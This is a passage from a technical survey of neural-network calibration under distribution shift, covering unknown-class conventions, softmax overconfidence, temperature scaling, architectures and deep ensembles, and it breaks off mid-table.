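The problem comes from the fixed list of labels. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, accepts new class names after training, so *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) can report ordinary ECE on classes that were absent from fine-tuning. For classifiers with a fixed list, the work has mostly been divided by type of shift. In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) observe that calibration researchers study covariate shift, while those who work on detection study semantic shift. Researchers who want to call a model calibrated on unknown classes have had to choose a convention.

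### A uniform prediction as the target

The simplest convention is to set a target prediction for inputs that have no correct label. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, expect a well-calibrated model to give each of its $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$ on inputs from unknown classes. They trained two text classifiers on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. BERT, a pre-trained language model, was more accurate than a small convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher (9.5% against 4.0%), and it was also overconfident on posts from the other five topics.

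Under this convention, the error is the distance from the uniform distribution. Tian and colleagues measure it with a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log (K p_k).$$

It is zero for a uniform prediction and 2.07 for the earlier example with 0.84 for cat and 0.11 for dog.

The uniform target can also be used in training. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) adds two terms to the loss. The first pulls the average confidence on familiar images towards the training accuracy, and the second pulls all $K$ probabilities towards $1/K$ on a large set of unrelated images. Penalizing only the largest probability did not work well, since another could rise instead. On CIFAR-10, this fine-tuning lowered accuracy slightly, from 94.65% to 93.86%. Without the first term,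 accuracy fell to 92.72%.

### An extra class for unknown inputs

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) instead gives unknown inputs their own label. A classifier with $c$ classes gets an extra class, $c+1$, for everything else, and error, ECE and NLL then have their usual meaning over all $c+1$ classes. Predictions of "unknown" made with confidence 0.9 should be right 90% of the time.

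Systems commonly produce such an answer by either rejecting the input or classifying it. The developer computes an uncertainty score $u(x)$ on held-out familiar images and sets a threshold that 5% of them exceed. The system gives "unknown" probability 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. A single rejected familiar image makes the NLL infinite because its true label gets probability 0, and the threshold guarantees some such rejections.

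Unified uncertainty calibration (U2C) makes the choice gradual. It relabels the most uncertain 5% of the held-out familiar images as "unknown", uses them to fit a function $\tau$ that turns the uncertainty score into one more logit, and applies the softmax to all of them:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x), \tau(u(x))\bigr).$$

If the cat logit is 5, the dog logit is 3, the other eight class logits are 0 and the extra "unknown" logit is 4, the probabilities are 0.64 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.24 for "unknown".

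Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested both methods with ImageNet classifiers. With the largest logit as the uncertainty score, U2C reduced ECE from 22.6% to 17.3% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs from unknown classes. On SSB-Hard, whose unknown classes look much like the known ones, ECE fell only from 51.8% to 49.4%. With a different uncertainty score, ECE on artistic renditions of known classes rose by 2.9 points. One likely reason for the modest gains is that U2C learns what counts as unknown from odd-looking familiar inputs, without any truly unknown ones.

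It also has to assume how common unknown inputs are, and the 5% is such an assumption. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) rescales the unknown-class probabilities so that their average matches a Good–Turing estimate. This classical method estimates the chance that the next label is new as the share of training examples whose class occurs exactly once. That makes sense for a species catalogue with many rare entries. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in every class, so the estimate is zero even if many later inputs are images of house numbers.

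The extra class and the uniform target are closely related. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the ideal prediction for each, assuming unlimited data and a known distribution of unfamiliar inputs. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is familiar and $p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)$ the probability of class $k$ if it is. Then

$$p_{\text{extra}}(k \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{uniform}}(k \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(k \mid x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

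A model with an extra class assigns the remaining $1-q(x)$ to "unknown", while a model trained with the uniform target splits it equally among the $K$ known classes. Suppose there are ten known classes, and an image is familiar with probability 0.6 and, if familiar, shows a cat with probability 0.9. The extra-class model gives "cat" a probability of 0.54, which is the true chance that "cat" is correct. The uniform-target model gives it 0.58. Its confidence is too high by $(1-q(x))/K$ even when it has learned its training targets perfectly.

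### Counting every unfamiliar input as an error

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier to predict uniformly on a large and varied set of unrelated images. The paper measures calibration on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar test inputs, and counts every prediction on the unfamiliar ones as wrong. A uniform ten-class prediction on an unfamiliar input therefore has a confidence of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.1. A model with perfect calibration on CIFAR-10 and uniform predictions on everything else would have an ECE of 0.05 on the pooled inputs. With 100 classes, the ECE would be 0.005.

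The paper reports three measures. The soft F1 score is high when the model's doubt (one minus its confidence) falls mainly on its mistakes. The other two use bins of about 100 predictions each. The mean absolute error is ECE with equal-sized bins, and the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which penalizes large gaps more, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

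The paper also suggests a simple way to remove the gap of 0.1, which is to stretch the confidence so that its lowest possible value becomes zero:

$$\hat p' = \frac{\hat p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

| Model | RMS error | Mean absolute error | Soft F1 score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 19.4% | 12.6% | 39.9% |
| Temperature scaling, stretched | 17.8% | 11.7% | 42.8% |
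| Outlier exposure and temperature scaling | 9.3% | 5.6% | 69.7% |
| Outlier exposure and temperature scaling, stretched | 6.7% | 4.1% | 73.9% |

Outlier exposure clearly helps. Its 5.6% is very close to the ideal model's 5% partly by coincidence, because stretching would bring the ideal model close to zero but brought the real one only to 4.1%.

Stretching isn't quite right for familiar images either. If an image is certainly familiar and its label has a 55% chance of being correct, stretching lowers the calibrated confidence from 0.55 to 0.50.

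Pooling also lets errors on the two kinds of input cancel within a bin. On an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, a model that gets every familiar image right but gives every input a confidence of 0.5 has a pooled ECE of zero. Pooled ECE also depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. The model in the earlier AUROC example had an ECE of 0 on familiar images and a mean confidence of 0.56 on unfamiliar ones. Its pooled ECE is 0.28 on an equal mix, but below 0.006 if one input in 100 is unfamiliar. An equal mix is convenient for comparing methods, but few deployed systems will receive one.

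Unfamiliar images with no correct label can also help to fit the correction itself. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, added some texture photographs to the familiar images on which they fitted temperature scaling and similar corrections. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. For single models, fitting with the added textures was the most effective correction under covariate shift, though better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images. For ensembles, adding the textures made that trade-off worse.

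### Histograms and separate scores

Many papers set no target for these inputs. Ovadia and colleagues plotted the distribution of predictions on SVHN and left the reader to judge. Such plots show confidence or entropy, and predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. A prediction of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog has an entropy of 1 bit, while one of 0.5 for cat with the rest spread evenly over nine other classes has 2.58 bits. A uniform prediction over ten classes has 3.32 bits. Entropy is therefore the better check on whether a prediction is close to uniform, while confidence matters more for a system that acts on the top label.

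Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, divided part of ImageNet into 266 known and 266 unknown classes and computed ECE and NLL only on the known ones. For the unknown classes, they reported AUROC and the share of images that exceed a fixed uncertainty threshold. These measures don't require a correct label for images from unknown classes, but AUROC ignores how high the confidence is.

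Kong and colleagues wanted a metric that depends on how high the confidence is. They flag an input as unfamiliar if the model's confidence is below a threshold, compute the $F_1$ score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and average it over thresholds from 0 to 0.5. A model with a confidence of 0.8 on unfamiliar inputs and 0.99 on familiar ones has a perfect AUROC but scores zero on this metric. The upper limit of 0.5 is a judgement call, and they also report results for 0.7 and 1.

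### The worst-case argument for uniform predictions

So far, the uniform target is only a plausible choice. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), Liu, Padhy and colleagues offer a proof that it is optimal in a certain sense, and they use the proof to motivate SNGP.

One approach divides all possible inputs into a training domain and everything outside it. The model can learn the label probabilities from data inside the domain but has no information outside it, so the approach allows any label distribution $p^*$ there. The model should minimize its expected loss under the worst such distribution. The approach measures loss with proper scoring rules rather than ECE, because a model that ignores the input can bring ECE to zero.

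The two regions do not overlap, so the total risk is a weighted sum of the risk inside and the risk outside. The prediction outside does not affect the risk inside, so one can minimize each separately. Nature can also choose independently at each input, so the worst case for the whole outside region is the worst case at each input. The remaining problem involves only one probability vector.

For the log score, nature does most damage by putting all its probability on the class the model considers least likely. The worst-case loss is

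$$\max_{p^*}\Bigl(-\sum_k p^*_k \log p_k\Bigr) = -\log \min_k p_k \;\ge\; \log K .$$

The smallest of $K$ probabilities can't exceed $1/K$, and it equals $1/K$ only when all are equal. The uniform prediction is therefore the unique optimum, with a loss of 2.30 for ten classes. For the Brier score the same choice by nature gives

$$\sum_k p_k^2 - 2\min_k p_k + 1 \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{K},$$

again with equality only for the uniform prediction. The prediction with 0.84 for cat has a worst-case log loss of 5.17 and a worst-case Brier score of 1.71, against 2.30 and 0.90 for the uniform one. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of proper scores that includes both.

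Combining the regions gives a mixture of the learned prediction and the uniform one, weighted by the probability that the input lies in the training domain. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same formula for the uniform target, but their result is not independent support because the loss they analysed already penalises non-uniform predictions on outliers.

The mathematics is sound, so any doubts concern the assumptions. Liu and colleagues name two, that nature is adversarial and that the classes are distinct in meaning. Both are reasonable for a model that predicts the course of a cancer, where an unfamiliar case might need a completely different treatment, but much less so for one that classifies a pickup truck. Suppose "truck" is an acceptable label for pickups at least 70% of the time, and nature can choose any label probabilities within that limit. The prediction with the lowest worst-case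 log loss is then 0.7 for truck and 0.033 for each of the other nine classes. Its worst-case loss is 1.27, compared with 2.30 for the uniform prediction.

A less obvious assumption is that the true label is always one of the $K$ known classes. This holds for a cat in a strange style, but not for a house number. If the true label is "none of these", a ten-class model gives it probability zero, so the log loss is infinite whatever the model predicts. The Brier score stays finite. If "none of these" counts as an eleventh class with probability zero, the score is $1 + \sum_k p_k^2$, which is smallest for the uniform prediction. This result doesn't assume a worst-case choice of label, so it seems the better argument for uniform predictions under true semantic shift.

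The argument for uniform predictions applies to proper scores but does not carry over to calibration error. If accuracy can take any value between 0 and 1, a confidence of 0.1 can be too low by 0.9, and a confidence of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case gap. The argument also does not solve the practical problem of estimating how likely an input is to lie in the training domain.

### Calibration under attack

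An adversarial image of a cat still shows a cat, so we can measure accuracy and compute ECE on attacked images. But calibration depends on the distribution of inputs, which the attacker chooses.

An attacker can make a well-calibrated classifier miscalibrated just by choosing which images to submit, without changing any pixels. If a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 100 images with a confidence of 0.9, about ten of the labels are wrong. An attacker who knows the true labels can submit only those ten images, and the classifier's accuracy is then 0 at a confidence of 0.9. To be calibrated against every such selection, a classifier would have to be right about every input an attacker could submit. Poor calibration under attack therefore doesn't show that the model was poorly calibrated on ordinary images.

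When every attack succeeds, the accuracy in each bin is zero, so ECE equals the model's mean confidence in its errors, as it does for house numbers. For the adversarial MNIST digits that Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network misclassified, ECE would be 0.976.

The ECE on successful adversarial examples depends heavily on when the attack stops. Suppose only two classes matter, and the attack raises the logit of the wrong class relative to the true one. If it stops as soon as the label flips, the two logits are nearly equal and the confidence is about 0.5. If it continues until the wrong logit leads by 2, the confidence is 0.88, and with a lead of 5 it is 0.99. The same network on the same images can therefore have an ECE of 0.5 or 0.99. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change will make almost any network's confidence look suitably low.

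Attacks that succeed only sometimes complicate comparisons further. Suppose an attack makes model A misclassify every image with a confidence of 0.5, while model B still classifies half the images correctly and has a confidence of 0.95 on all of them. ECE is 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, but a system that acts only on predictions with confidence above 0.9 would act on all of B's errors and none of A's. Reporting accuracy under attack and mean confidence on errors separately shows this difference. The two models also face different altered images, so even a fair comparison does not use a common test set.

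A large enough perturbation leaves an input with no correct label. Kong and colleagues create artificial unfamiliar inputs by taking a single large step in the direction that raises the loss, much like FGSM, and train their model towards uniform predictions on them. After a small step of this kind, the original label is still correct. Conventions also differ on abstaining. In Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz's scheme, an altered image of a known class keeps its label, so answering "unknown" is an error, whereas a study of attack detection would count that answer as a success.

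Proper scores are more reliable here, because a uniform guess has an NLL of 2.30 whatever the attacker does. On the misclassified MNIST digits, the true class received an average probability of at most 0.024, so the NLL was at least 3.7, much worse than the uniform guess. A low NLL is weaker evidence than a high one, because a stronger attack, or one aimed at the confidence instead of the label, may still raise it.

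## Why is a softmax classifier confident far from its training data?

A softmax classifier gives a uniform prediction only when its logits are equal. The training loss depends only on the training images, so ordinary training does not make the logits equal on unfamiliar inputs. The output there depends on how the network extrapolates, which is often towards higher confidence.

### Distance from the boundary

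The output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the list of features. With only two classes, cat and dog, the probability of "cat" depends on a single number, the difference $d$ between the two logits:

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(h)}}, \qquad d(h) = (w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{dog}})\cdot h + b_{\text{cat}}-b_{\text{dog}} .$$

The points where $d$ is zero form the decision boundary, which is flat (a straight line if there are two features). The size of $d$ is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and $d$ is positive on the cat side and negative on the dog side. The confidence therefore depends on how far the features are from the boundary. The distance to the training data does not appear in the formula.

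Suppose there are two features, the boundary is the vertical axis, and the logit difference is 0.5 times the distance from it. The training cats form a small cluster around the point (6, 0), where the difference is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. A strange image at (40, 0) is far from every cat, but the logit difference there is 20, so the confidence is within a few billionths of 1. At (6, 1000), which is much farther from the cats, the confidence is 0.95 again, and at (0, 1000), on the boundary, it is 0.5. An unfamiliar input gets a low confidence only if it lies near the boundary.

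### The theorem for ReLU networks

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, the hidden layers before this flat boundary do not prevent high confidence on distant inputs. The class consists of networks whose hidden layers use only piecewise linear operations, such as max pooling and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. It includes the standard ResNets.

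Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The logits are therefore piecewise linear. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and each logit has one linear formula in each region.

Now take an image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ move outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that a region containing two points also contains the segment between them, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$ with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. If class $k^*$ has the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$, its probability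 is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\exp\bigl(\alpha\,(v_k-v_{k^*})\cdot x + a_k-a_{k^*}\bigr)} .$$

Every slope difference in the sum is negative, so all the exponentials shrink to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence tends to 1. In the two-class example, the logit difference is 5 at distance 10 and 10 at distance 20, which gives confidences of 0.993 and 0.99995.

The proof requires the largest slope to be unique. This holds for almost every $x$ if no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in any region, and identical weights are very unlikely in a normally trained network.

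The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a fixed range, say from 0 to 1, and the ray soon leaves it. They therefore tested the effect by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. When they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, 99.9% of them still had a confidence above 95%. A network can therefore be overconfident on valid images too, although these are very odd ones, because scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum.

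The theorem also does not cover vision transformers. Their standard design rescales the features to a roughly fixed size just before the output layer, which limits the logits. The confidence therefore need not tend to 1, but the logits can still be large enough to produce confident errors.

Nor does the result hold for every classifier. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on training points:

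$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from all the training points $x_l$, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the prediction is nearly uniform. Hein and colleagues also proved this, but such a model is difficult to train. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried a related design on their 266 known ImageNet classes and could not make it competitive.

### The largest softmax probability as a baseline

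Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that softmax confidence works fairly well for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the theorem alone would suggest it is useless. Their method, the softmax baseline, is often called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). It flags the inputs with the lowest confidence and needs no extra training.

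They first used it to detect errors on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, although the mean confidence of the wrong predictions was 0.80. They then mixed the test images with unfamiliar inputs:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
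| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the digit classifier is 91% confident about pure noise, but it is even more confident about most real digits, so the AUROC is still high.

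The method did worse when the out-of-distribution inputs resembled the training data. The AUROC was 0.75 for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested on posts from five others, and 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on blogs.

The baseline remains competitive. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz compared eight training methods and several uncertainty scores on ImageNet, and scores computed from the softmax output did best. The results are still a concern for deployment. An ordinary network with entropy as its score had an AUROC of 0.87, but it caught only 38% of images from unknown classes when the threshold was set to flag 5% of known images.

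Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared two ways of detecting errors on clean images. One was maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the other was a score that measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation. MSP was better on average in every family of models they tried. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 0.057 higher, and it needed a fraction of the computation.

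### Why the baseline works on natural images

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) try to explain this contradiction in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They note that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on common image tasks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

Part of their explanation is the arrangement of the decision boundaries. Training tends to produce class weight vectors $w_k$ of similar length and evenly spread directions, about 96 degrees apart when there are ten classes. The features of each class cluster tightly along its weight vector. This leaves a lot of room between the clusters, near the boundaries, where confidence is low.

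Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the output weights matters by freezing them in various patterns in a small network and training the other weights on three of the MNIST digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% for every pattern, but the AUROC for distinguishing those digits from pictures of clothing was high only when the output weights were evenly spread or learned freely.

The arrangement alone would not help if unfamiliar images produced large features, as they do along Hein and colleagues' rays. On natural images, the features usually shrink instead. The hidden layers learn to respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, such as ears or wheels, and an unfamiliar image contains fewer of these or has them in unusual combinations. If the constants $b_k$ are small, a logit is approximately

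$$w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $k$. Halving the length of $h$ halves every logit. For the image with a cat logit of 5, a dog logit of 3 and eight zeros, that lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.49.

*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that the length of $h$ alone detects unknown classes very well, and that applying the softmax noticeably weakens detection. The second result is plausible because the softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

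I find this account more useful than the theorem for predicting where the baseline will fail. The baseline detects a lack of familiar features, so it should miss unfamiliar objects that have many of them, such as a pickup truck, which has wheels and a windscreen.

 

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods for recognising unknown classes also rely on the absence of familiar features. Small output weights suppress features that do little to distinguish the known classes, but those features may be the ones that would reveal an unknown class. The paper's method uses the features from before and after this suppression, and it outperformed earlier methods on several architectures.

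Pearce and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. On common image benchmarks, they attribute more of the failures to overlap, where an unfamiliar image has features like those of a training class, than to extrapolation, the problem in the theorem. No score computed from the features alone can detect such an image. Pretrained networks had less overlap.

Training on outliers can strengthen the baseline. When Hein and colleagues added noise images with a uniform target to the training data, a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on SVHN fell from 0.80 to 0.33 with no loss of accuracy, but its mean confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.76.

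### Temperature scaling

The baseline ranks inputs but leaves the confidence itself too high. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling to correct it. The method divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} .$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label and accuracy don't change.

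To choose $T$, the developer freezes the network, runs it on held-out images with known labels, and minimizes the negative log-likelihood. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes this step as

$$\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl[\mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)\bigr]_{y_i} ,$$

where $z_i$ now stands for all the logits of image $i$. The problem is convex in $1/T$, so it has no false minima, and Guo and colleagues solved it in a fraction of a second. Setting the derivative to zero shows what the fit achieves: averaged over the held-out images, the logit of the true class equals the logit that the model's own probabilities predict.

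Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number, works very well on clean test images. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Multiplying the logits by a full matrix is more flexible, but it overfitted the held-out images and raised ECE to 25.5%. Most of the miscalibration on familiar images seems to be general overconfidence, which a single number can correct.

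But an average over familiar images contains no information about a particular unfamiliar one. In the earlier example, the logit difference is 0.5 times the distance from the boundary. If every held-out image lies at distance 6, where the confidence is 0.95, and the network classifies 82% of them correctly, the best temperature is about 2.

| Distance from the boundary | Logit difference | Confidence | Confidence with $T=2$ |
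|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 20 | above 0.99999999 | 0.99995 |

The network now has the right confidence on familiar images, but it is still almost completely confident about the strange image at distance 40. A larger $T$ would only make the overconfidence start farther away, and it would make the network underconfident on familiar images. Scaling also hardly improves the ranking. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz found that it had little effect on detecting unknown classes.

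One remedy is to give each input its own temperature. Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features are from those of known images. When Roschewitz and colleagues tested it on realistic shifts, it improved calibration substantially on mammograms, worsened it in some tests on tissue slides, and changed it little on several other datasets. *TrustMix* (2026), a newer correction that also needs only clean data for fitting, had the lowest or tied-lowest ECE on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but its advantage in NLL was less consistent.

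### Architecture and pretraining

How much correction a network needs depends on its design and training, and the typical error has changed over the years. In Guo and colleagues' 2017 experiments, ECE grew as networks became deeper or wider. It was also higher with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration, but the pattern suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as accuracy improved.

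Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found no such general trend among 180 models from 16 families, tested on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Vision transformers and the MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better under shift.

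The amount of pretraining made little difference. One ResNet-based model had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues therefore point to architecture as a major factor, though the families also differ in other ways. They also warn that ECE depends on the number of bins, which determined whether the more accurate of their ResNet-based models looked better or worse calibrated.

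Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident rather than overconfident on clean ImageNet images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the vision transformer.

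The newer networks' ECE also fell as image corruption became more severe. Much of this fall reflects underconfidence on clean images rather than robustness, because accuracy dropped towards a confidence that was already too low. Temperature scaling on clean images removes that underconfidence, and it left EVA worse calibrated on the most severe corruptions than it was without scaling.

The advantage of transformers did not carry over to medicine either, as convolutional networks were better calibrated on all four of Hekler and colleagues' biomedical datasets. A ranking from ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of which networks will be better calibrated on a specialised task.

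Pretraining does seem to help on such tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. After a further test, they attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size. This need not contradict the findings of Minderer and colleagues, who compared different large amounts of pretraining, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none.

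Still, a large pretrained model can be overconfident. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On 2,000 questions, its mean confidence was 0.999 and its accuracy was 55.6%. Part of this gap may come from how the test computed confidence from the probabilities of very short answers. A system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have accepted all the wrong ones, because every answer met that threshold.

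## How much do ensembles help under shift?

Two copies of a network trained from different random initial weights will both label nearly all the training images correctly, but on an image unlike any of those, one may confidently predict "cat" and the other "ship". A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several such copies, so its confidence drops where they disagree. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it divides the logits of every image by the same number.

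### How to build a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to train. The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the training loss. The usual loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), already is one, so most classifiers need no change here.
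2. Start several networks (five by default) from different random weights. Train each one separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order.
3. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training image, compute an altered copy with the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel value by 1% of its range, and minimize the sum of the losses on the image and the copy.
4. For a new image, average the predicted probabilities.

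With $M$ networks, called the members of the ensemble, and $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$, the last step is

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}.$$

Many older ensembles of decision trees train each member on its own random resample of the training data. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with networks, the results got worse. Random initial weights and a random order of training examples already made the networks different enough.

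On ImageNet, the NLL fell from 0.959 for one network to 0.809 for five and 0.789 for ten, while the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% and 18.7%. Adversarial training improved results at every ensemble size on MNIST, but on SVHN its benefit was small and shrank as the ensemble grew.

The main competitor to ensembles was Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training. MC dropout also does this at test time and averages the predictions of several passes through one network. This avoids training more networks, but on MNIST and SVHN, MC dropout had worse accuracy, NLL and Brier scores than an ensemble with as many members as MC dropout had passes.

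### Disagreement and shared errors

Suppose an ensemble has three members and there are three classes (cat, dog and ship). Each member gives its top label a probability of 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each. The average of their predicted probabilities depends on whether their top labels match. Entropies are in bits.

| Top labels of the members | Confidence of the ensemble | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
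|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, ship | 0.33 | 1.58 | 0.16 | 1.42 |
| cat, cat, dog | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| cat, cat, cat | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

When ensemble members confidently disagree, their averaged prediction is less confident than any of their individual predictions. But if every member confidently labels a picture of a house number "cat", averaging doesn't reduce the overconfidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used letters to test an ensemble trained on MNIST digits. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

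The last three columns are the split into total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, written for a finite number of members:

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathcal{H}(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}.$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members to their mean, also known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. An ensemble's entropy is therefore at least as high as the average entropy of its members.

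For the Brier score, disagreement turns directly into a better result. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the fact that the ensemble beats its average member by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{BS}(p_m) - \mathrm{BS}(\bar p) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k}).$$

If the picture shows a cat and the members' top labels are cat, dog and ship, their average Brier score is 1.29 and the ensemble's is 0.67. The identity holds for every image and every label, so even on badly shifted data an ensemble's Brier score can't be worse than the average of its members' scores. The same is true of NLL, but not of the expected calibration error (ECE).

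### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the gain from ensembles persists under shift. They compared seven methods on 20-layer ResNets for CIFAR-10 and most of them on 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet. The ensembles had ten members. The methods also included variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution for each weight and averages predictions over random draws of the weights. They also tested versions of variational inference and MC dropout that need less computation because they apply only to the last layer.

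The table shows quartiles of ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.129 |
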